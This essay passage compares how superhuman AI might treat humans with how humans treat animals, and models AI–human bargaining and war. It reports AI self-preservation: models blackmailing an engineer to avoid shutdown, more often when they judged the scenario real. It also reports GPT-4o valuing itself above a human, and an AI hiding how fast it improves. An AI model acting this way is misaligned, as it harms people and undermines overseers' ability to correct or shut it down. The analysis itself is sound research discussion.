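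The history of farming fits Singer's account much less well. In 1379, a court in Burgundy tried a herd of pigs for trampling a child. Three were executed, and the duke pardoned the others. The trial showed little concern for pigs, but six centuries of growing knowledge and wealth have not stopped people from killing them. People now know that a pig can't commit murder, and they know far more about how pigs think and what frightens them. The same growth in knowledge and wealth has made it possible to kill far more pigs, about 1.48 billion a year.

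Concern for animals may well have widened even as the scale of farming grew. A medieval villager who cared nothing for chickens could mistreat only the few he owned, while a modern poultry company can raise millions of them in crowded sheds even if its managers feel rather sorry for them. Similarly, even if an AI's concern for weaker beings grew with its intelligence, its power over them would grow too, and they could end up worse off.

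Moral concern among humans may have widened through pressure from excluded groups as well as through reasoning. Slaves, women and colonised peoples could argue their own case, and many of them rebelled, went on strike or eventually voted. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* links the trend towards social equality to a roughly equal distribution of intelligence, and warns that intelligent machines could reverse the trend by making that distribution unequal. If this is right, the abolition of slavery is weak evidence about how AI would treat humans, and the treatment of pigs is more relevant. The paper proposes regulating the motives that people design into the machines.

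Some experimental evidence also suggests that reasoning doesn't always widen concern. In *Liking but devaluing animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) asked some participants to think emotionally and others to think deliberatively. Those who deliberated treated dogs more like other animals, as Singer would expect, since there is no obvious reason for a dog to matter more than a pig. But they also favored humans over animals more strongly than the emotional thinkers did. This hardly refutes Singer, because a few minutes of deliberation in an experiment is very different from centuries of public argument. It does suggest that people can use reasoning to make their existing ranking more consistent without giving it up.

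Even an AI that cared about all sentient beings might be bad for humans. *Moral value for sentient animals* argues that it is incredibly hard to design a moral system that includes every sentient animal without causing human extinction, ecological collapse or some ludicrous outcome. About eight billion people share the planet with vastly more birds, fish and perhaps sentient insects. An impartial AI that gave each of these animals even a small weight might decide that humans take up too much room. People who hope for a kind AI usually mean one that is kind to humans in particular, which is closer to the partiality that Singer objects to.

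### Good's meta-golden rule

I. J. Good, the British mathematician who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, is said to have proposed a moral rule for a world with superhuman machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had stated it. Vinge called it a wonderful, paradoxical idea, but said most of his friends didn't believe it because the benefit of following it was so hard to explain.

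The ordinary golden rule, to treat others as one would like to be treated, often benefits those who follow it because the others can return the favour. A farmer who helps with his neighbour's harvest can expect help with his own. Under Good's rule, the farmer is kind to his chickens and hopes for kindness from someone else, who may not know how he treated them.

As a moral claim, the rule requires consistency. Suppose someone says that AI must never farm humans because humans can suffer. Chickens can suffer too, so she has to either object to chicken farming or find a better reason. She might say that humans deserve more because they can plan their lives and talk about right and wrong. But a superhuman AI might have abilities that no human has and that matter as much to it. She could also say that every species should look after its own. That is consistent, but then she can't call an AI unfair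 for looking after AIs, although she can still try to stop it. This argument doesn't depend on anyone ever building a superhuman AI.

The moral claim that humans should show concern for less intelligent beings doesn't establish how AI will behave. People often infer from it that AI will treat humans as humans treat animals, or that treating animals better now would make AI kinder later. A junior manager who bullies his assistant has no right to complain when the director bullies him, but being nice to the assistant won't make the director any nicer unless the director notices how the manager behaves and cares about it, or is copying him.

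An AI might copy humans because it learns from their writing, but it isn't obvious what it would copy. Human writing contains both a general pattern of the strong using the weak and a specific preference for humans. An AI that picked up the pattern might treat humans as farmers treat chickens, while one that picked up the preference would protect humans and go on farming chickens. Developers also train their models on much more than a record of human conduct, so an AI need not behave in either way.

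AI might also judge humans partly on their moral behaviour, as Van Belle (2026) expects a sentient superintelligence to do in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*. But an AI that condemned people for their cruelty to chickens would have to care about chickens. If it cared about weak creatures in general, it would probably have some concern for humans too, though it might still close their farms without their consent. An AI that cared about neither chickens nor humans would have no reason to judge anyone.

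Van Belle also gives a self-interested reason for an AI to follow Good's rule, which he calls "recurprocity". The AI may one day face a more powerful successor, and by treating humans well, it can hope that the successor will treat it well in turn. This requires the successor to know what the first AI did and to want to reward it. The successor has a similar motive only if it expects to meet something stronger still. An AI that was sure it would always be the most powerful would have no such motive, and if every AI knew which one that would be, the earlier ones could lose their motive too. The motive is more likely to last if no AI can be sure that it will never meet a stronger one.

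An AI could also get good treatment from its successor more directly, by helping to design it. Humans can do this now with AI. Someone worried about how AI will treat people is much more likely to help by working on how developers train it than by giving up eggs in the hope that AI will notice, though there may be other good reasons to give up eggs.

Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports his principles and that his confidence in each is subjective. He has high confidence in recurprocity and low confidence that more conscious beings are more moral. He also has high confidence that AI would put its own needs above those of humans, so by his own account recurprocity would have to compete with selfishness.

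Vinge suggested more modestly that if humans were able to follow Good's rule, that might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. On this view, human conduct is evidence about such kindness, not a cause of it. A powerful species that made sacrifices to treat weaker ones well would at least show that power and kindness can go together. Human treatment of gorillas provides a little of this evidence, and human treatment of chickens provides much less.

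Some people prefer to make the case to AI directly. In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) updates an open letter to future AIs, asking them to be nice to life on Earth. The letter is partly an attempt to work out which arguments might make sense to minds whose concepts and values could be very different from human ones. Singer's argument is an obvious candidate, since it is meant to persuade anyone who reasons. But it starts from a need to justify oneself to others, which an AI might never feel if it didn't need humans' agreement.

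### How current AI models value animals

Researchers can test how existing models judge the treatment of weaker beings. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,003 statements approving of the use of animals, such as praise for a new pigskin jacket. They asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. They called 49% of the statements about fur wrong, compared with 28% of those about meat, a pattern also found in Western public opinion.

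This benchmark counts every acceptance of leather or meat against a model, and many people would accept them too, so a low score isn't necessarily a moral failing. Comparing models is more useful, and more capable models did not consistently condemn more of the statements. For example, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet called 30%, 19% and 21% of them wrong. These models are old by the standards of late 2026 and companies trained them in different ways, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that concern for animals comes automatically with intelligence.

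Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models the tests that psychologists had used on people. On the seven-point Speciesism Scale, the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while Americans scored about 3.6. In the sinking-boat dilemmas, however, the models nearly always saved one human, even over a hundred dogs or pigs, and so favoured humans more than the adults had. In the disease dilemmas, when a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental capacities, all seven models rated saving either as equally right. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacities, five models favoured saving it and two favoured neither.

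Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give less weight than people do to species and more to mental capacity. On that reading, the models save the human from the sinking boat because they treat humans as having richer minds than dogs. This should worry people more than ordinary speciesism would, because a superhuman AI that ranked lives by mental capacity would rank humans below itself. But the disease dilemmas mention hardly anything except capacity, which may have led the models to rely on it. The researchers don't know whether an irrelevant trait would have influenced the answers just as much. The tests were also probably in the models' training data, and some models may have detected that they were being tested.

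When the models wrote freely, their answers followed human convention more than the animals' mental capacity. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four of them to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models went along with 59% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. Pigs are roughly as intelligent as dogs, so the models seem to have absorbed the habits of the people whose writing they learned from. Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues have used questions from Reddit and invented ones to study a more practical problem, the risk that a model's answers lead to harm to animals.

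These tests leave out how a model would weigh humans against AIs. In the 2025 paper *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied this by having models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then calculating which set of values would best explain the choices. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The method behind that result can make a weak preference look like a firm one. A model that has to pick one of two outcomes can't answer that it has no preference, and small changes in wording may change its choice. In the disease dilemmas, every model chose the neutral answer for equally capable patients when it was available. The same model can also seem to strongly favor humans in one test and be indifferent to species in another, so a single figure for how much it values a human life probably reflects the question as much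 as the model.

Giving these answers also required no sacrifice from the models. Filling in the Speciesism Scale requires none from people either, but their scores correlated with what they donated and ate. To test whether a model's stated values also predict its behaviour, researchers would need to give it a task in which protecting a weaker being interferes with achieving the goal.

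## Bargaining: why people make agreements with foreigners and not with chickens

A foreign merchant doesn't need his customers to care about him for his own sake. If they stop paying, he can stop delivering, and in most countries he can sue them even though he can't vote there. A hen can't withhold her eggs or sue, so she depends entirely on people's moral concern. Humans who couldn't count on an AI's moral concern would want to be in the merchant's position, which would require that the AI gain something by dealing with them and lose something by cheating them.

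### Creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species living among humans that could reason, but was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought humans would have a duty to treat these creatures gently, but would owe them no justice. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever the humans wanted. Hume believed people follow rules of justice and property because the rules are useful to them, and humans would gain nothing by following those rules with these creatures. *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures would still be rational enough to obey orders, give up their possessions and resent their position.

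Hume said that humans plainly stand in this position towards animals. He added that Europeans' great superiority over the "Indians" had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position and to abandon both justice and humanity. On this account, chickens and conquered peoples differ from the foreigners with whom people make agreements because they lack the power to resist, not because of their species. Hume's word "imagine" is apt, because conquerors can overestimate their advantage. The Mapuche, for example, resisted so successfully that Spain negotiated treaties with them from 1641.

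Hume thought that women in many countries lived in similar slavery, but that they could usually charm individual men into breaking with the rest. The remark is condescending, but a group too weak to resist a united stronger group may do better if it can win over some of the stronger group's members.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum rejects the idea that justice requires rough equality of power and criticises theories that treat justice as a contract for mutual advantage. As a review in Australian Book Review explains, nobody gains much by contracting with those who can give little in return, so this reasoning leaves out people with severe disabilities, poor nations and animals. According to Crip HumAnimal (2020), a blog on disability and animals, such theories make good treatment of these groups a matter of compassion, whereas Nussbaum makes it a matter of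 justice. She argues that each creature has a claim to a minimum of what its kind needs to flourish, such as health, movement and company, whether or not it could ever hurt or help anyone. The Australian Book Review reviewer found it appealing to extend justice to animals but thought it led Nussbaum to conclusions that were "a little loopy".

Nussbaum's account of what people owe one another is more convincing than Hume's. A woman who has had a stroke doesn't lose her right to her house because she can no longer defend it. But that right protects her only if those stronger than her accept it and act on it. In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum argues that the growing inclusion of disabled people is evidence that people aim at justice for its own sake. It is some evidence, but disabled people and their relatives also campaigned and voted for these changes, and anyone who opposed them might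 become disabled later. An AI would never become human, and if it didn't already care about justice, Hume's passage would be the better guide to how it would behave.

### Why nobody trades with ants

People who doubt that AI would bother to make agreements with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace thinks they are wrong about the reason, because ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks inside walls and chasing other insects off crops. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. Grace estimates that a colony could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. People could also offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, which would be better for both people and ants than poison.

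Humans can't force ants to clean pipes, because killing the ants wouldn't get the work done. According to Grace, trade with ants also fails, because nobody can tell them what to do or what they would get for it, and an ant may not remember an agreement five minutes later. Humans and AI can already talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them.

She is right about the obstacle, but removing it might not be enough. One reply to her lists further conditions for trade, most importantly that nobody could build something that did the ants' work with fewer resources. Another points out that people communicate quite well with dogs, yet they got better behaviour from wolves by breeding them into dogs, not by negotiating. Among humans, language has often made forced labour easier, since an owner can tell a slave exactly what he wants and what will happen if he doesn't get it. Hume's creatures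 could presumably talk too, but workers can't be sure of being paid unless they are able to refuse the work.

Humans would also have to be worth dealing with. For an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person, waiting a day for an answer would be like a person waiting nearly three years. The AI couldn't use humans for any job whose result it needed before it could continue, but it could still order other work in advance, just as people buy timber from trees that took decades to grow.

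People's unreliability is probably a bigger problem than their slowness. An AI could hold back payment until a person had finished a job, but it would still have to check the work, and checking a program can take nearly as much effort as writing it. Once checking took more effort than doing the job, the AI would have no reason to hire anyone. Promises to stay out of the way, like the ants' promise to leave the kitchen, are easier to check. But an AI would pay for such a promise only if that took fewer resources than moving people by force.

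Nobody can make promises for all of humanity either. A government can sign an agreement, but the next one may cancel it, and people who never agreed may sabotage it. An AI with plans lasting centuries might think an elected government is about as bad at remembering agreements as an ant is. Human businesses deal with unreliable partners by keeping each deal small and going to court when a partner breaks one.

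### Making peace worth more than war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights they would need to do business in the same way. They aim to protect humans, whether or not AIs have welfare. They consider AIs that are very roughly as capable as humans and have goals that humans don't share. Under current law, such an AI belongs to a company, which has good reason to delete or retrain it. The AI therefore has reason to stop humans from doing so, and because governments would back the company, it might see all humans as a threat.

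Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and an AI. Humans "attack" by, for example, shutting the AI down or changing its goals, while an attack by the AI is anything that permanently prevents humans from pursuing their own goals. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
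| **Humans attack** | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

If the AI leaves humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't solve it, because if one side broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

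Protections like those in animal cruelty laws don't reliably solve it either. Suppose humans promise never to delete the AI but still make it work for them, and that this promise moves 1,500 of their 5,000 to the AI. The AI prefers obeying for 1,500 to fighting for 1,000, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if winning were worth only 3,999 to humans, the arrangement would fail, because the AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. The promise is also hard to believe, because humans lose every unit the AI gains.

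Both sides gain from a contract. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side and is small enough for a court to enforce. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. The AI would also need a corporation's rights to own property and to sue, so that nobody could confiscate its earnings or damage the AI with impunity.

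Peace is then the best outcome for both, but each side has reason to choose it only if it expects the other to do the same. How confident a side has to be depends on how much trade is worth. If trade is worth V to each side in the long run, and the other side will trade with probability p and otherwise attack at once, then trading gives pV on average and attacking gives 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is better when p is greater than 1,000/(V − 4,000).

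| Long-run value of trade to each side | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Trade that is barely better than war therefore provides little safety. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to exploit, because giving up some of the profit from exploiting them would show that humans mean to cooperate.

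The model may make trade look better than it is, because it leaves out both impatience and the chance that the AI will stop needing humans. Salib and Goldstein say that including impatience would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But if the first deal is worth 3 to the AI and each later one is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 5,000. With one deal a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would prefer to attack. A small daily chance that it would stop needing humans would have the same effect.

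The prize for winning is also fixed at 5,000, although a victorious AI could keep using what it seized. If it could earn 4 units a day from human land and power stations, and 3 from trading with their owners, peace would never be the better choice, however many deals they made. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails once humans have nothing to offer. They hope that comparative advantage will postpone this for a long time, perhaps indefinitely.

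Trade seems to reduce violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups historically traded. They also note that few governments tax non-citizens so heavily that their contract and property rights become worthless, since that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. Governments don't always see this. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of many merchants of Jewish descent, and foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal because they could lose what a partner owed them if he was arrested.

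Critics of rights for AIs object that whatever limits the law sets, some AI will gain by secretly breaking them. An AI allowed to own factories might still profit from a pandemic that killed its human competitors. Contracts can't remove that temptation, but they make punishment possible. A court can fine an AI that has savings or ban it from a market, whereas an AI that expects its owner to delete it anyway has nothing to lose by breaking the law.

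### When one side is getting stronger

War destroys things, so there should always be some division of the spoils that both sides prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they may still fight is a commitment problem, where a side would later have an incentive to break the agreement and nobody could stop it.

Suppose humans and an AI share resources that yield 100 units a year for ten years. If they fight, each side loses 90 units in the war, and the winner takes everything from then on. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning in the first year but only 20% from the second year on. Fighting at once would give humans an average of 710 units (0.8 × 1,000 − 90).

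| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | 710 | 110 |
| A split of 75 to 25 every year, if both keep to it | 750 | 250 |
| The most the AI can credibly offer humans | 190 | 810 |

Both sides prefer the 75–25 split to war. But in the second year, fighting would give humans only 0.2 × 900 − 90, or 90 units. The AI could then offer them 90 units for all nine remaining years, and they would do no better by refusing. Even if it gave them everything in the first year, they would get 190 in total. Humans who understood this would attack immediately, even though they know that everyone would be better off if both sides kept an agreement.

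This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were willing to risk war partly because Russia was growing stronger. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but others expected it to push harder once it could. Similarly, an AI might sincerely offer humans a fair deal but be unable to bind its later, stronger self. Humans would then have reason to shut it down while they could, and it would have reason to hide how fast it was improving.

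Salib and Goldstein think contracts avoid this trap because trade creates wealth instead of moving it around. But a much stronger AI could dictate the prices too. If trade with the AI added to the yearly 100 units and war ended the trade, the AI could keep nearly all the extra from the second year on. In the example, humans would prefer peace only if the first year's trade was worth more than 520 units to them, which is over five times the yearly yield of all the shared resources. Trade would protect humans in later years only if something preserved their share of the gains, such as competition between AIs for human customers or a court that no AI could overrule.

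What humans offer also matters. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. The computing time in the vaccine deal is a similar concession, since it could make the AI more capable and improve its position in the next negotiation. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism operates in disputes over strategic assets, preventive wars and first strikes. Fearon argues, however, that a deal should be possible if the two sides can trade such assets in small amounts and no single transfer changes the balance of power sharply. That favours many small transfers of computing time over one large grant.

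Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to get human oversight before improving their own abilities, and they could not buy weapons or political influence. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Humans could also prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI more than it would hurt humans. These measures would help most if they kept the balance of power from shifting quickly, because once it had shifted, AIs would no longer need to obey the rules.

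An agreement that both sides prefer to war can still be close to surrender for one of them. In the example, humans accept 90 of 900 units because war would be worse for them.

### Political membership without equal ability

Humans who lost their bargaining power would need political arrangements that didn't depend on it. The Canadian writers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka designed such arrangements for animals in their 2011 book *Zoopolis*. Kymlicka was already known for his work on the rights of immigrants and national minorities, and the book applies similar categories to animals.

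| Status | Animals | Human model | What humans might have beside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Dogs, cows and other domesticated animals | Citizens, including people with severe cognitive disabilities | Membership of a society run by AI, with influence on its rules |
| Residence without citizenship | Pigeons, foxes and others that live among people | Migrants who live in a country without fully joining it | A right to stay, with fewer services and duties |
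| Sovereignty | Wild animals in their own habitats | Independent nations | Land that AI neither settles nor governs |

Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that humans owe domesticated animals citizenship because humans brought them into society and made them dependent on it. A cow can't vote or understand a law, but she can show which pasture she likes and whom she wants to be near. People who know her well can interpret these preferences and speak for her. The idea comes from the disability movement, which has argued that someone who needs help to express her wishes can still take part in political life. Citizenship would end the slaughter of domesticated animals, entitle them to medical care, and give them duties, such as learning not to bite.

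Wild animals mostly avoid people and manage their own lives, so Donaldson and Kymlicka would treat them as sovereign communities. Humans could not take over their land and would have to limit pollution and other harm that spreads into it. Pigeons and foxes fit neither category, since they live in cities without wanting human company. They would have a secure right to stay but couldn't expect people to feed them or protect them from hawks.

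None of these arrangements requires the weaker side to be clever, useful or dangerous, so they are both an answer to Hume and a possible model for humans living alongside AI. Humans would be easier to include than cows because they can say what they want, but the AIs would still have to want to know. An AI meant to interpret human wishes might also find it easier to change them, as breeders did with dogs. Citizenship would therefore require AIs to leave people's preferences alone even when different ones would be easier to satisfy.

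Sovereignty would demand less understanding from AI but more restraint. AI would have to refrain from using some land and energy, even as its own needs grew. Some AIs might respect the border while others ignored it. A cow citizen could not take a farmer to court herself, so a human would have to do it for her. Similarly, if humans could no longer defend their own rights, some AIs would have to enforce those rights against other AIs, and accept the burden without expecting anything from humans in return.

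## How deep the gap is, and what changes when the weaker side builds the stronger

A cow can show which pasture she prefers, but she will never follow an argument about property law. An immigrant who can't follow such an argument when she arrives can learn the language or hire a lawyer. Humans living beside superhuman AI would be more like the cow if the capability gap is a difference in kind, and more like the immigrant if it isn't. But humans would have an advantage that cows never had, because they are building the stronger party.

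### Could humans understand whatever an AI understands?

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch argues that the gap can only be one of degree. He starts from the idea that all thinking is computation. A computer with the right small set of basic operations can imitate any other computer, given enough time and memory. Human brains can perform those operations, so they can think anything an AGI can. The only differences are in speed and memory, and people can use technology to increase their own, as they have done since they invented writing.

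In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks some truths may be as far beyond humans as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch argues that any special brain part needed to grasp such truths would be a kind of computer, so engineers could build a device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain, and a person could have it fitted. He says the same about someone born without whatever part of the brain produces love.

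Patel objected that over a fifth of American adults in one literacy survey couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch attributed their difficulty to what they had learned and wanted to learn. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to study it. Patel answered that identical twins raised in different families get very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some unmeasured trait the twins share. This explanation isn't very convincing, but his main argument doesn't depend on it, because that argument allows for people adding whatever hardware they lack.

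Time is a more serious problem. A laptop performs at least a billion simple operations a second. A person working through them on paper, one each second, would need about 32 years to reproduce one second of the laptop's work. She might also finish with no idea what the program was for, because she could follow every step without understanding the whole.

Even an AI that explained itself well could leave people behind. If a person needed a year to understand each hour of its research, she would be 24 years behind after one day. This is a difference in degree, since she could catch up with enough time, but the AI would keep working in the meantime. Deutsch expects the same technology to speed up human thought. But an AI can use a faster chip as soon as someone installs it, and nobody yet knows how to make a brain think faster by attaching one.

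### Ants with human servants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow managed to make humans serve them without changing human brains much. He assumes that the ants' method works, so disobedience isn't the problem, and asks whether the ants could give any instructions that would turn out well for them. He answers with a series of invented memoirs by the ants' human servants.

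| What the ants arrange | What the humans do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans help with tasks the ants know | Build bridges and spear anteaters | They never study disease, and colonies die out |
| Humans find it satisfying to kill anteaters | Farm anteaters and release them beside colonies, to spear them | Some anteaters eat many ants first |
| Humans may only give information | Tell the ants where food and predators are | They can't explain a deadly fungus to an ant |
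| Humans may only act in ways the ants recognise | Lead infected ants away from the colony | They may not use a fungicide, and many colonies collapse |
| Humans may do anything except alter the ants' way of life | Fill other planets with scientists who protect the ants | The ants can't leave Earth, even if they might have liked to |
| Humans do what the ants would want if they understood more | Set up a council to decide, and send some ants off at nearly the speed of light | The question of what the ants would want may have no answer |

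The ants can only write rules in terms of things they know. Strict rules prevent the humans from curing the fungus, and loose ones let the humans decide what is good for ants. People often face a milder version of the anteater problem, such as when a bonus scheme rewards the wrong thing. But they can usually see afterwards what went wrong, whereas the ants could not understand an anteater farm even if someone described it to them.

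The story assumes that ants could never understand, so it can't show that humans would be in the same position. Conitzer recognises this, and considers the possibility that superhuman AI will understand every subject only about as well as a talented person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then still take a useful part in decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of human comprehension, since people have made little progress in a century towards grasping it intuitively. That example is weak, because physicists who lack a good mental picture of quantum mechanics can still use it to design lasers, whereas an ant can do nothing with the theory of infectious disease.

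Humans also know that they don't know everything. A patient with no medical training can tell a surgeon to do whatever seems best, but to wake her before amputating a leg. She can ask for a second opinion or refuse an operation that nobody can explain to her. These precautions protect her only if the surgeon describes the choice honestly and in words she understands, and a superhuman AI might have some options that can't be explained in words humans understand. But many of the outcomes people most want to avoid, such as dying or losing their homes, can be described without advanced concepts.

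The AI proofs of 2026 fit Deutsch's view better than the ant story. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Geoffrey Hinton's delight when an AI proved a result associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. People had missed the connection, but they could recognise it once they saw it. Mathematics is the most favourable case, however, because people can check the steps of a proof, usually with much less effort than it took to find them. They can't check a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals that way, and might learn only years later whether it was any good.

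AI is also still worse than people at some things. Gopnik (2026) argues this from child psychology in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*. Children learn a great deal by picking things up, dropping them and seeing what happens, and a model trained mostly on text has had little chance to do that. Models have also made strange mistakes on easy questions. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton recalls asking GPT-5 whether he had won the Nobel Prize. It said he hadn't, and that he was confusing it with the Turing Award. GPT-5 is an old model now, and later ones may well not make this mistake.

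People outthink ants in nearly every way, but AI has so far been far ahead of people in some respects and behind in others. This unevenness doesn't make AI safe. Conitzer thinks an AI might design and release a deadly organism while still understanding the world less well than humans do in some ways. He finds this scenario more realistic than the idea that AI has little further to go. People could therefore lose to an AI even if they were capable of understanding all its ideas.

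### Companies as superhuman agents

In Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson argues that people already live with agents more capable than any individual, and he calls any ordinary corporation "a superintelligence of sorts". Hanania gives the example of Walmart, which runs stores, payroll and deliveries on a scale no single person could manage. A company has goals and keeps trying to improve itself, but it improves slowly and faces rivals. Hanson thinks companies are reasonably well aligned with the rest of society. He puts the chance that an AI would suddenly improve itself and end the world at less than 1%.

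Hanania asked whether a more intelligent being might improve much faster than humans do, just as human societies have improved much faster than chimpanzee societies. Hanson replied that investors already put money wherever improvement is cheapest, including into clever people and companies, and that the world economy still grows fairly steadily. To overtake everyone, an AI would have to be the first to find a much easier way of doing something very important. This is a good argument against one AI taking over from a basement, but a weaker one against many AIs that together improve faster than people can follow.

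Companies are also made of people. Nobody understands everything Walmart does, but somebody understands each part, and employees can explain their part to a judge, refuse an order or go to a newspaper. Companies also make decisions only as fast as their people can discuss them. A company run entirely by AIs might have none of these features. Hanson's comparison therefore shows that people can live with agents much more capable than any one person, but companies are more capable because of their scale and organisation, and they still depend on human minds.

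Companies are made up of people, but they haven't always been well aligned with everyone outside them. The East India Company, for example, began as a trading business and came to rule much of India with its own army, until the British government took over in 1858. The people of Bengal presumably thought it less well aligned than its shareholders did.

### What humans can do to an AI that hosts cannot do to immigrants

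A country can choose whom to admit, but it doesn't shape immigrants' characters before they arrive, and chickens had no influence over what humans became. AI developers, however, train AI on human writing, reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, and can examine its inner workings. If any of this reliably produced an AI that cared about people, fears based on how humans treat chickens or gorillas would be much less justified.

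Learning from human writing makes AI less foreign than the word "alien" suggests. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reports that Hinton used the word that October and added that people have only a couple of years to adapt. But unlike visitors from another planet, an AI has learned from millions of human books. It knows what a promise is and why people fear death, so it is unlikely to harm them out of ignorance. It could still use that knowledge against them, as a con artist does. Hinton suggests choosing the training material more carefully, since nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, but he told Zhao that this wouldn't solve the whole problem.

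The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks Hinton is wrong to talk about AIs as beings. According to Lichtenberg, Marcus calls the products of language-model research "interactive fiction", trained to predict what real beings would write. Lichtenberg comments that much of the urgency would disappear if Hinton were wrong. Whether AIs are beings does matter for whether anyone should worry about their feelings. But an AI that only produces interactive fiction could still rob somebody if it can send emails and move money and its story includes a robbery.

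### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known attempt to breed an animal for its temperament began in Siberia in 1959. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev took silver foxes from fur farms, where most of them snapped at people or shrank away. His team tested how each pup reacted when a person tried to feed and touch it, then bred only the tamest, about a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males. They didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would be inherited.

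By the tenth generation, 18% of fox pups whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported in 1999 that the figure had reached 70 to 80%. Some foxes also had floppy ears or curly tails, which nobody had selected for. The starting animals descended from foxes that Canadian farmers had been breeding for decades, so they weren't fully wild, and this may explain some of the changes in appearance. It doesn't explain the change in temperament, because foxes that the team bred separately for aggression became fiercer.

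The tame foxes' stress hormones also fell, so the breeders had changed more than outward behaviour. But foxes, like the dogs in Boudry's comparison, don't know to hide their aggression from a breeder, and an AI might.

The stronger side also did the selecting. A keeper could cage a fox that bit and refuse to breed from it, and the fox could not prevent this. Humans have this kind of power over AI for now. To get the same benefit, they would have to finish selecting before they lost that power, and the result would have to last afterward. Nobody has tested whether it would last with foxes, because the keepers always remained more powerful.

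Belyaev selected for tameness alone, whereas AI companies also want systems that customers will pay for. Hinton compares the race between these companies to the conflicts between bands of chimpanzees that, in his view, made humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton expects that competition to make the smartest AI will produce beings that aren't nice to people. That prediction is too simple. Customers don't like rude or treacherous assistants, so companies also have a commercial reason to select for good behaviour. But they see that behaviour mainly in tests and ordinary use, so, like the breeders of broilers, they may get side effects they weren't measuring.

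### Good behaviour and good motives

Two sets of experiments from 2025 show how behaviour in training can differ from behaviour elsewhere. In the first, which Hinton mentioned to Zhao, Anthropic had models act as an email assistant at an invented company, where they read that an engineer planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Models from several companies threatened to reveal the affair, although their developers had trained them to be harmless. In one version, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the cases where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

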